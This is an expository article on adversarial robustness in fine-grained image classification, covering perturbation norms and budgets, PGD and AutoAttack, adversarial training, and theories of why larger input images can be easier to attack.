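# How image resolution and class similarity affect adversarial robustness in fine-grained image classification

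## Terms, datasets and the comparison at issue

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which the classifier keeps returning the right label after someone has slightly altered the picture to make the classifier fail. An altered picture that makes it fail is called an adversarial example, and the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. In *RobustBench*, which introduced a public leaderboard of defences, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) put the literature on adversarial robustness at more than 3,000 papers.

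Much of what those papers report comes from the CIFAR-10 dataset, which contains 32×32-pixel images in ten classes such as ships, frogs and trucks. Fine-grained classification means telling apart the subcategories of a single category. *Bilinear CNNs for Fine-grained Visual Recognition* (2015) gives the example of distinguishing a Boeing 737-300 from a 737-400. Fine-grained datasets have larger images than CIFAR-10, and their classes are more numerous and look more alike. Either difference could plausibly help an attacker. In *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features*, Nakka and Salzmann (2020) expected similarity between classes to help attackers and noted that hardly anyone had studied this.

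### Attacks and budgets

A colour image is a list of n = height × width × 3 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. The input dimension, n, is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified image x as any valid image within distance ε of x that the classifier labels differently. The maximum distance ε is the perturbation budget.

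Distance must be measured with a norm, and two are most common in the field. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value in the image by up to eight of the 256 brightness levels. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over all of them. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench uses budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. These allow different attacks, since shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 change of about 1.74. A third measure, the per-pixel distortion or MSE, is the squared ℓ2 change divided by n. For ImageNet, the RobustBench budget drops to 4/255 in ℓ∞. How to convert a budget from one image size to another is a separate problem.

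Croce and colleagues take their perturbation budgets from earlier work, which chose them so that no permitted change should alter the true label. This clearly holds for a frog and a truck, but it is less obvious for two sparrow species that differ by a slight tint.

The standard way to search for adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker knows the network completely and picks a loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient of L with respect to the pixels gives the direction to move each value to raise the loss. In the ℓ∞ version, the attacker moves every value by a small step α in that direction, moves any value outside the budget back to its edge, and repeats. Nakka and Salzmann, for instance, take ten steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

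PGD does not always find an adversarial example when one exists. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Croce and Hein later traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the network's confidence in the right class approaches 100%. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the computed gradient was zero at almost every pixel value, so PGD could not make progress and the model looked robust. Dividing the network's outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. This is a case of gradient masking,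 in which misleading gradients weaken the attack and make the network seem safer than it is.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that have survived so far:

- PGD with an automatically adjusted step size, on the cross-entropy loss
- the same procedure on a loss that ignores the scale of the outputs
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that crosses into another class
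- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and simply queries the network up to 5,000 times

On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. Its second and third attacks target nine specific wrong labels per image, which covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 199 on a dataset of 200 bird species. If those nine include the species that look most like the correct one, leaving out the rest probably has little effect on the measured robust accuracy.

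The main defence is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a single objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, (x, y) is an image and its label drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, and δ is the change to the image. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, but on the attacked images. In practice, each training step runs PGD on the current batch and then updates the weights on the result, so ten-step PGD adds ten forward and backward passes before every update.

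### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy (RA) is the share of all test images that it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate (ASR) has a different denominator: among the images the classifier got right to begin with, it is the share that the attack turns into errors. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, connect the three:

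RA = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

Of N test images, the classifier labels N × clean accuracy correctly before the attack. The attack causes it to misclassify a fraction of these equal to the attack success rate (ASR). Dividing the number still correct by N gives robust accuracy (RA), so RA = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR). Images misclassified before the attack count as wrong throughout.

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Nakka and Salzmann tested two bird classifiers that share an architecture at test time, against ten-step PGD at 8/255. The first had gone through adversarial training. The second had seen only clean images, with an extra training term that pushes the features of different species apart. Per 1,000 test images:

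| Model | Correct at first | Still correct under attack | Lost to the attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 549 | 169 | 380 | 69.2% |
| Trained on clean images with the separation term | 804 | 218 | 586 | 72.9% |

By robust accuracy the second model wins, 21.8% to 16.9%. By attack success rate it loses. It comes out ahead on the first measure because it had so many more correct answers to lose. (Ten-step PGD is also a fairly weak test for a model that never saw an attack in training, and its 218 survivors might not outlast AutoAttack.)

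Robust accuracy (RA) is the relevant measure for someone deploying the model. ASR is more useful for judging how close a typical photograph is to being misclassified, because low clean accuracy reduces RA regardless of the attack. But ASR can also mislead, since a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "frog" has an ASR of zero and a clean and robust accuracy of 10%. Clean accuracy differs a great deal between datasets, so comparing results across them requires at least two of clean accuracy, RA and ASR. RA measured with an attack is only an upper bound, because a better attack might have found more errors.

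### The datasets

| Dataset | Classes | Stored image size (pixels) | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 objects and animals | 32×32 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 objects and animals | 32×32 | 500 |
| ImageNet (standard benchmark version) | 1,000 of all kinds | varies; networks commonly take 224×224 crops | about 1,280 |
| CUB-200-2011 | 200 bird species | roughly 500×500 | about 30 |
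| Stanford Dogs | 120 dog breeds | varies, 100×105 to 2,448×3,264 | 100 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 car models | varies | about 42 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 aircraft variants | 1 to 2 megapixels | 33 or 34 |

The CIFAR-10 row follows Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, reports 11,788 images, and TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists the standard split as 5,994 for training and 5,794 for testing. Nakka and Salzmann give 5,394 training images, which looks like a mistake because adding their own test count leaves the total 600 short. The splits for Stanford Dogs (12,000 training images) and Stanford Cars (8,144) also come from the catalogue, and the range of image sizes for Stanford Dogs comes from Meta Album, a collection of image datasets. *Collecting a Large-Scale Dataset of Fine-Grained Cars*, by Krause, Deng and colleagues,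 introduced Stanford Cars with 197 classes, but the released version has 196. *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft*, by Maji, Rahtu and colleagues (2013), sets aside a validation set as large as the training set, and training on both gives about 67 images per class.

The table has no column for class similarity because these dataset descriptions don't quantify it, but they do show that it varies within a dataset. Wah and colleagues point out that a pelican and a sparrow differ dramatically, while some pairs of species are nearly indistinguishable even to expert bird watchers. Maji and colleagues trained a pre-neural classifier on their aircraft photographs, and it recognised the Eurofighter Typhoon 94.1% of the time but the Boeing 737-300 only 6.1%. Both classes had the same number of photographs at about the same resolution. The 737 variants differ mostly in length, and Maji and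 colleagues suggest that counting windows may be the best way to tell them apart.

### What changes between CIFAR-10 and birds

Now put two published numbers side by side. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack at 8/255. The adversarially trained bird classifier above kept 16.9% at the same nominal budget. It is tempting to read the gap of 29 points as the price of large images, or of similar classes. But at least five things changed along the way:

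- Pixels. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input values. The bird classifiers take 224×224 crops, which is 150,528 values, 49 times as many.
- Number of classes. It goes from 10 to 200, which gives the attacker more wrong answers to aim for and lowers the score from blind guessing from 10% to 0.5%.
- Class similarity. Frogs and trucks give way to pairs of sparrows.
- Images per class. They fall from 5,000 to about 30. Croce and colleagues mark the leaderboard entries that used extra training data, because extra data clearly raises both clean and robust accuracy, so a shortage alone could account for a good part of the drop.
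- Pretraining. Researchers usually train CIFAR-10 networks from random weights. The bird classifiers started from weights already trained on ImageNet.

The two experiments also differed in ways not on this list. They used different architectures, and Mądry and colleagues trained against multi-step PGD, while Nakka and Salzmann trained against a single-step attack that needs less computation. The bird photographs were cropped around the bird, and random rotations, distortions and flips had made the training set thirty times larger.

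The five factors also do not all change robust accuracy in the same direction. Pretraining may well raise it while scarce data lowers it, so the effect of any one factor could be larger than the 29 points. ImageNet pretraining is also more relevant to some fine-grained datasets than to others. The Stanford Dogs photographs come from ImageNet, and Caltech, which hosts the bird dataset, warns that the dataset's test images may overlap with ImageNet's training images. Aeroplanes are rarer in ImageNet than birds are, so pretraining prepares a network less well for them.

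In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) adapted one network, pretrained on 224×224 images, to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB, Stanford Dogs and other datasets, and attacked all of them at 1/255. This fixes the architecture, the pretraining and the nominal attack budget, but Li and colleagues note that the datasets still differ in class separation, image resolution and similarity to the pretraining data. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 thumbnail to 224×224, for example, adds pixels without adding detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier studies of input size, many of which compared datasets with different content and so could not isolate the effect of dimension.

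A cleaner design uses the same photographs throughout and changes only one property. To vary image size, one can shrink the photographs. Class similarity is harder to isolate. The aircraft labels form a hierarchy, so one could train on the same photographs grouped into 100 variants, 70 families or 30 manufacturers, but this would also change the number of classes and the number of images in each.

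The single comparison therefore raises several questions. What counts as an equally strong attack on a 32×32 image and a 224×224 one? If only the image size changes, do adversarial examples become easier to find, and is there a mathematical reason to expect this? At a fixed size, does a smaller perturbation cause an error when the classes look alike? Part of the gap may come from training, since adversarial training takes a lot of computation on large images and there are only about 30 photographs per species. Starting from a network that is already robust on ImageNet might partly compensate for these limits. For anyone choosing a defence, the practical question is whether the one that works best on CIFAR-10 also works best on birds and cars.

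## Comparing attack sizes across image sizes

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and the bird classifier of Nakka and Salzmann were attacked with the same nominal budget, 8/255. But the bird images have 49 times as many values to change, so this budget allows an attack seven times as large in the ℓ2 norm. Whether the two attacks were equally strong, and whether larger images are easier to attack, therefore depend on the norm used to measure attack size.

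### Converting between the units

Let δ be the change to an image, with values δ₁ to δₙ, and let ε be its ℓ2 size. By the definition of the MSE,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon^2 = n\cdot\text{MSE}.$$

The square root of the MSE is a typical change per value, and multiplying it by 255 gives brightness levels.

If ε is instead an ℓ∞ budget, no |δᵢ| exceeds ε, so the squared changes sum to at most nε² and the ℓ2 size is at most ε√n. The attacker reaches that limit by changing every value by the full ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, √3,072 is about 55.4, so a budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 size of up to 1.74. For a 224×224 colour image, √150,528 is about 388, so 4/255 allows up to 6.09.

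| Budget | Image side (pixels) | ℓ∞ | Largest ℓ2 | Largest MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary for CIFAR-10 | 32 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Customary for ImageNet | 224 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Nakka and Salzmann, birds | 224 | 8/255 | 12.17 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Li and colleagues, all datasets | 224 | 1/255 | 1.52 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The ImageNet budget is half as large as the CIFAR-10 budget in ℓ∞, a quarter as large in MSE, and 3.5 times as large in ℓ2.

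These are upper limits, so they cannot be used to convert an ℓ2 budget back into an ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image lets the attacker change every value by about 2.3 levels, or a single value by 128. However, a classifier that withstands every ℓ2 change up to r also withstands every ℓ∞ change up to r/√n, because those changes have an ℓ2 size of at most r. With r = 0.5, this guarantee covers changes of up to about 2.3 brightness levels at 32 pixels but only a third of a level at 224, which is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record.

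An ℓ2 radius therefore has to grow with the image if it is to mean the same thing per value. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) does this with CIFAR-10 images resized to 32, 48 and 64 pixels, for which the training radius rises from 0.435 to 0.6525 to 0.87. Each of these comes to about 2/255 per value. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule for the ℓp norms, the family to which ℓ2 and ℓ∞ belong:

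$$\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty\, n^{1/p}$$

For p = 2 this is the √n above, and for p = ∞ the budget does not change with image size. The rule keeps the average ratio of the image's ℓ2 norm to the perturbation's ℓ2 norm the same at every resolution.

### A classifier that shrinks the image first

In one case, we can calculate exactly how robustness should change when an image gets larger and nothing else changes. Let f be a classifier for small images with n values. For a given image, let r and s be the sizes of the smallest changes that make f fail, measured in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ respectively. We enlarge the image by replacing each pixel with a b×b block of copies, which gives nb² values. To classify the large image, we average each block back to one pixel and apply f.

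If an attacker adds a change δ to the large image, f receives only the block averages of δ, written δ̄. An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers averaged, so the attacker needs an ℓ∞ change of at least s. Copying each pixel's change from the small attack to every pixel in the corresponding block achieves exactly s.

For ℓ2, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. In each block j,

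$$\bar\delta_j^{\,2} \le \frac{1}{b^2}\sum_{i\in \text{block } j}\delta_i^2, \qquad\text{and summing over blocks,}\qquad \|\bar\delta\|_2 \le \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{b}.$$

f fails only if δ̄ has an ℓ2 size of at least r, which requires δ to have an ℓ2 size of at least br. As before, copying the small attack achieves this minimum, because each squared change then occurs b² times. Its MSE is (br)²/(nb²) = r²/n, the same as for the small image.

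So the smallest successful ℓ∞ change and MSE stay the same, while the smallest successful ℓ2 change grows by a factor of b. When the image size increases from 32 to 224 pixels, b is 7, so an attack that needed an ℓ2 change of 0.5 now needs 3.5, even though the classifier is no better or worse.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a version of this for all classifiers. They enlarged MNIST, which contains 28×28 images of handwritten digits, by a factor of b per side by repeating pixels. If every classifier for the original digits is open to attack at ℓ2 size ε on some share of a class, then every classifier for the enlarged digits is open to attack at bε on at least that share, and the converse also holds. Consistent with this, the ℓ2 range that adversarially trained networks withstood doubled from 28 to 56 pixels and again from 56 to 112.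 Networks with ordinary training became less robust as the digits grew. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to weak training, because the theorem rules out image size itself as the cause.

The same scaling holds for provable guarantees. In randomized smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. The ℓ2 radius within which that answer provably cannot change is proportional to the noise level. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that averaging each 2×2 block of pixels before classification doubles this radius. Averaging four independent noise values halves their spread, so the large image can have twice the noise and still have the same noise level as the small one after shrinking.

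At least one trained classifier comes close to this baseline without having the averaging built in. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) trained a linear classifier to tell threes from sevens at 28×28 pixels and again at 200×200, with a little random noise added to both sets. Both versions had an error rate of 2.7%. The ℓ2 change needed to fool them on 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 at the small size to 31 at the large one, a factor of 6.7, compared with 7.1 for the baseline.

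Both inequalities hold for any large photograph, not only for one made by repeating pixels. Any 32-pixel classifier can therefore be turned into a 224-pixel classifier by shrinking the input first, and theّ result is at least as robust in ℓ∞ and MSE, and seven times as robust in ℓ2. If a trained 224-pixel network does worse than that, the extra pixels alone cannot explain it. Shrinking does lower clean accuracy, because it discards detail such as the windows on a Boeing 737, which can hardly be counted at 32 pixels.

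The averaging does matter, though. If the classifier instead keeps only the top-left pixel of each block, it gives the same answers on repeated pixels, but the attacker can leave the ignored pixels alone. The smallest successful ℓ∞ change is still s, the ℓ2 change is r instead of br, and the MSE falls by a factor of b², or 49 when b is 7. By MSE, the large image looks far easier to attack than the small one, while by ℓ2 or ℓ∞ it looks equally hard. This classifier fails to use the robustness the larger image offered, but ℓ2 shows this only when compared with the baseline br, and ℓ∞ does not show it at all.

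### A measured case

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained separate networks on the same photographs at four sizes. They report robustness as the MSE at which 90% of the images that were initially classified correctly are misclassified. The table shows their most robust model on Food-30, a dataset with 30 classes of food photographs. The model is an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer network). The MSE column comes from their paper, and the other columns are calculated from it. The conversion to ℓ2 is exact because all images in a row have the same n, so the image at the 90% mark is the same in either unit.

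| Image side (pixels) | MSE for 90% success | Typical change per value (levels) | ℓ2 change | ℓ2 baseline, from the 64-pixel network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 128 | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 | 2.71 | 3.94 |
| 256 | 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 | 4.12 | 7.88 |
| 400 | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 | 5.22 | about 12.3 |

As image size increases from 64 to 400 pixels, the MSE needed to fool this network falls by a factor of 5.6, while the ℓ2 change needed rises by a factor of 2.6. Larger images are therefore easier to attack when the change is measured by MSE, but harder when it is measured by ℓ2 norm.

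The last column mostly resolves that disagreement. Fooling a 400-pixel classifier that first averaged its input down to 64 pixels would take an ℓ2 change of about 12.3 (the figure is approximate because 400 is not a whole multiple of 64). Fooling the trained network takes 5.22, or 42% of that baseline. In MSE it takes 18%, which is the square of the ℓ2 ratio. Relative to this baseline, networks with larger inputs are less robust in both units.

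It is less clear how much the shortfall matters. The shrink-first classifier would have the same clean accuracy as the 64-pixel network, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues observe that networks with smaller inputs typically have lower clean accuracy. The 90% is also taken from a different set of images in each row, since each network is scored only on the images it classified correctly. A photograph classified correctly only at 400 pixels may well be close to being misclassified, and it would lower the figure at 400 without having counted at 64.

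### Where 8/255 and 4/255 come from

The usual perturbation budgets are conventions. The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 goes back at least to Mądry and colleagues. Requiring that a perturbation preserve the true label sets only an upper limit on the budget. If 8/255 meets this requirement on CIFAR-10, so do 6/255 and 2/255.

The choice of ℓ∞ has a similar history. Mądry and colleagues wanted the permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity. They adopted the ℓ∞ norm because recent work had treated it as natural, and left more comprehensive notions to future research. That earlier work was by Goodfellow and colleagues, who, according to Tanay and Griffin, chose ℓ∞ in 2014 because digital devices round brightness to fixed steps and so do not register changes below a certain size. Tanay and Griffin call this "a reasonable but arbitrary choice". The rounding argument also doesn't justify the customary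 attack sizes, because 8/255 is eight rounding steps, which is large enough for a device to register.

Pixel norms also seem to have become common through habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveys 32 papers and finds that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

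The step from 8/255 to the customary 4/255 for ImageNet does not follow from any conversion either. Holding ℓ∞ or MSE fixed would leave the budget at 8/255, while holding ℓ2 fixed at 1.74 would cut it to about 1.1/255.

This limits what we can conclude from a leaderboard. Croce and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 62.8% at 8/255 and an ImageNet network with 25.3% at 4/255. The ImageNet attack was half as large in ℓ∞, but at 224 pixels its ℓ2 allowance was three and a half times as large. We therefore cannot tell from these scores which network faced the stronger attack, or infer that ImageNet is so much harder that its network does worse even against a weaker one. We also cannot attribute the difference to image size, because the datasets differ in their classes too.

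Testing with a single budget also measures robust accuracy at only one attack size. Two networks with equal robust accuracy at 8/255 could differ widely at 2/255. The smallest change that succeeds on each image, as in the Food-30 figures, is more informative for a question about attack size.

The convention is easier to defend within ImageNet. Networks on the leaderboard take inputs of different sizes, and Croce and colleagues apply 4/255 to all of them, arguing that an ℓ∞ budget constrains each value independently. This budget allows twice as large an ℓ2 change to a 448-pixel input as to a 224-pixel one. The shrink-first derivation supports using the same budget, since the network with larger inputs could shrink them by averaging and be no worse off. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks are not fully comparable, and treat input size as a design choice like the architecture.

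### Which unit matches what a person sees

The total ℓ2 change is a poor guide to how visible a perturbation is when the same photograph is compared at two image sizes. If a picture and its perturbation are enlarged by a factor of b per side and both versions are shown at the same physical size, they look alike, although the ℓ2 change is b times as large. The per-value units do not have this problem. Tanay and Griffin judged the perturbations on their digits equally visible at 28 and 200 pixels, while the ℓ2 change rose nearly sevenfold and the MSE fell by only about a tenth. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues are more cautious, saying that their scaling "could correspond to a constant human perception-threshold", and they regard finding a norm that faithfully reflects perception as a separate project.

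MSE has one clear advantage over ℓ∞, the other per-value unit, because it accounts for how many pixels change. As Tanay and Griffin point out, changing the corner pixel by ε and changing the whole image by ε count the same in ℓ∞, though no viewer would confuse them.

But equal MSE does not guarantee equal visibility either. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* shows a photograph of a hummingbird at 56 and 224 pixels, with random noise of the same strength per value on both. The bird is easy to make out only in the larger version. This example bears on visibility only indirectly, because making out a bird through noise is a different task from noticing the noise. Averaging 4×4 blocks of the large image would cut the noise to a quarter of its strength, and the eye presumably does something similar. Averaging removes most of a fine pattern but preserves a coarse one. Two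 perturbations with the same MSE can therefore differ in how much they disturb a viewer, and the gap can widen as images get larger.

Some researchers reject pixel norms as measures of visibility altogether. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives counterexamples. Rotating an image slightly produces a large distance, but people hardly notice the change, whereas removing a few important edges produces a small distance and an obvious change. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) take the view that the norms do not correlate with human judgment. They collected people's ratings of attacked images and tested fifteen other fidelity measures as possible replacements.

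Researchers disagree about what should replace them. One candidate is the distance between the activations that two images produce in a neural network. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* found in a behavioural study that neither a distance of this kind nor any pixel norm fit human perception. A year later, *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reported the opposite for LPIPS, a distance computed from network activations. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, LPIPS correlated at 0.94 with how easily people noticed the alteration. The two findings may be compatible, since a measure can rank attack settings well on average and still misjudge individual images. In comparisons across image sizes, a falling MSE, as on Food-30, therefore shows that the attacker needs less change per value. Only a test with viewers could establish whether people would also find the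 change harder to see.

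## Theories of why larger inputs could be easier to attack

A classifier can average a larger image down to a smaller one before classifying it, so larger images need not be easier to attack. However, trained networks such as the Food-30 one are less robust than this baseline. One explanation, concentration of measure, attributes the vulnerability to the geometry of high-dimensional space. Two others attribute it to the way people build and train networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues take the latter view, arguing that higher resolution should help a classifier, so the problem probably lies with classifiers rather than images.

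### Many small gradients add up

Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the n values of an image. For a small change δ,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i .$$

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget ε maximizes this sum by moving each value by ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ. The loss then rises by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the |gᵢ|. With an ℓ2 budget, the best change points along g and raises the loss by ε times the ℓ2 norm of g.

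Random changes of the same size raise the loss far less, because their effects mostly cancel. If all the gᵢ are similar in size, the ℓ∞ attack raises the loss about √n times as much as random signs typically would. That is a factor of 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224×224 image.

Whether the attack itself gets stronger with n depends on how the gᵢ shrink as n grows, and here Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point to the way networks start out. Take a single neuron connected to all n pixels. Engineers draw its starting weights at random around zero, and they want its output to have the same spread whatever the number of inputs. The variance of a sum of n random terms grows with n, so each weight needs a variance proportional to 1/n, which makes its typical size 1/√n. The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel is simply that pixel's weight. Adding up n of them gives

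$$\|g\|_1 \approx n\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n} = \sqrt n, \qquad \|g\|_2 \approx \sqrt{n\cdot\frac1n} = 1 .$$

The effect of an ℓ∞ attack would stay constant only if the weights shrank as 1/n, as they do in averaging. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier predicted that the effect would grow in proportion to n, because they did not account for the weights shrinking as n grows.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √n result for deep fully connected and convolutional networks. They assume ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input), about half of them active, and independent starting weights with mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs. A deeper or wider network has more paths from a pixel to the output, but the weights along each path are smaller. These two effects cancel exactly, so the architecture hardly matters. Replacing convolutions that skip pixels with average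 pooling does reduce the gradients, however, and the theorem does not cover networks with residual connections, such as ResNet-50.

Increasing image size from 32 to 224 pixels per side multiplies √n by seven, so an ℓ∞ attack on the untrained network can be one seventh the size and have the same effect on the loss. An ℓ2 attack must be the same size at both resolutions to have the same effect, whereas under the averaging baseline it would have to be seven times as large at 224 pixels. The claim that vulnerability grows as √n in every norm assumes that the ℓ2 budget grows with the image.

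A larger loss gradient also does not necessarily mean that a smaller change to the image will cause an error. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss but leaves every predicted label the same, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge. The size of the change needed depends on the gradient relative to how far the correct class's score exceeds the others, and training alters both. Experiments on trained networks are therefore needed to test whether the theorem predicts how easily they can be attacked.

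They first trained many small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with different defences at different strengths. Vulnerability to PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.5% of the pixel range depended almost entirely on the average gradient norm, regardless of the defence. Then they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability grew with it. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, so it cannot explain the difference in vulnerability.

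Adversarial training weakened the increase in vulnerability with image size and, when strong enough, removed it. At equal clean accuracy, the networks were then about equally vulnerable at all four image sizes, as though they had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels. Accuracy began to fall at about the training strength where the increase disappeared.

The √n growth therefore persists under ordinary training but not under strong adversarial training, at least on images made of repeated pixels. However, the attacks in the enlargement experiment changed each value by only 0.08% of the pixel range, which is about a fifth of a brightness level and 39 times smaller than 8/255. A first-order approximation is most accurate for changes this small, so the same pattern may not hold at the usual attack budgets.

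The same team repeated the test on images with real detail, about 80,000 ImageNet photographs grouped into 12 classes, at 256 pixels and at smaller sizes. Vulnerability again grew with image size. But this time adversarial training achieved a much better balance of accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so shrinking images first was not the best available defence. The Food-30 figures also suggest that adversarial training recovers part of the loss. If that network had followed the √n rule exactly, the ℓ2 change needed to fool it would have been the same at 64 and 400 pixels, but it rose by a factor of 2.6.

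Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, and the gap grew as √n. They suggest that networks tend to return to their initial gradients away from the training images, which would help explain why the starting weights might still matter after training. This would be a particular concern for a dataset with 30 photographs per species, though they did not test one.

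### Most of a high-dimensional cube lies near any boundary

Concentration of measure leads to a much stronger claim, because it covers every possible classifier. An image with values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube of volume 1, and a classifier divides the cube into one region per class. Shafahi and colleagues take a class whose region fills no more than half the cube. They prove that a random image of that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability

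$$P \ge 1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

(Their theorem has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identify this as a typo, and the proof supports π.)

The proof takes the set of points outside the class's region, which fills at least half the cube, and expands it to include every point within ε. An isoperimetric inequality, which limits how slowly a set can grow when it expands in all directions, shows that the expanded set covers almost the whole cube. The remaining points are the safe ones, and the fraction in the formula is an upper limit on their volume. At ε = 2, this limit is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, even though 2 is small compared with the distance of 55 between opposite corners of the cube for CIFAR-10.

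U is the peak density of the class, meaning the highest concentration of its images anywhere in the cube. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, the lowest possible value, while a class confined to a region of volume v has U of at least 1/v. The probability that an image from the class is a safe point is at most U times the volume of the safe points.

For a fixed ℓ2 distance, n does not appear in the bound. It enters when ε grows with the image, as it does at a fixed MSE, where ε² = n·MSE:

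$$P \ge 1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi n\cdot\text{MSE}}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\cdot\text{MSE}}}.$$

At an MSE of 10⁻⁴, the safe volume is at most 11% of the cube for 32×32-pixel images and about 10⁻²² for 224×224-pixel images. If U stays bounded as n grows, the bound approaches 1 for any fixed MSE above zero, so almost every image in the class becomes vulnerable.

The theorem gives no such guarantee for the usual ℓ∞ budgets. The formula is the same, except that ε is now the largest change to any one value. At ε = 8/255 the fraction is about 5, which makes the guaranteed probability negative. Shafahi and colleagues constructed sets that nearly reach their ℓ∞ limit, so a better proof would not improve the guarantee much.

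Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that U is the weak point of their argument. Neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, which packs each class into a small part of the cube and makes U large. When they enlarged images of digits, U grew exactly as fast as the exponential shrank, so the two cancelled. They also compared digits enlarged to 56×56 with CIFAR-10, which has almost the same number of input values (3,072 against 3,136) and also has ten classes. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images, which spreads each class more widely and lowers U. Their explanation implies that the complexity of the images matters more than their size.

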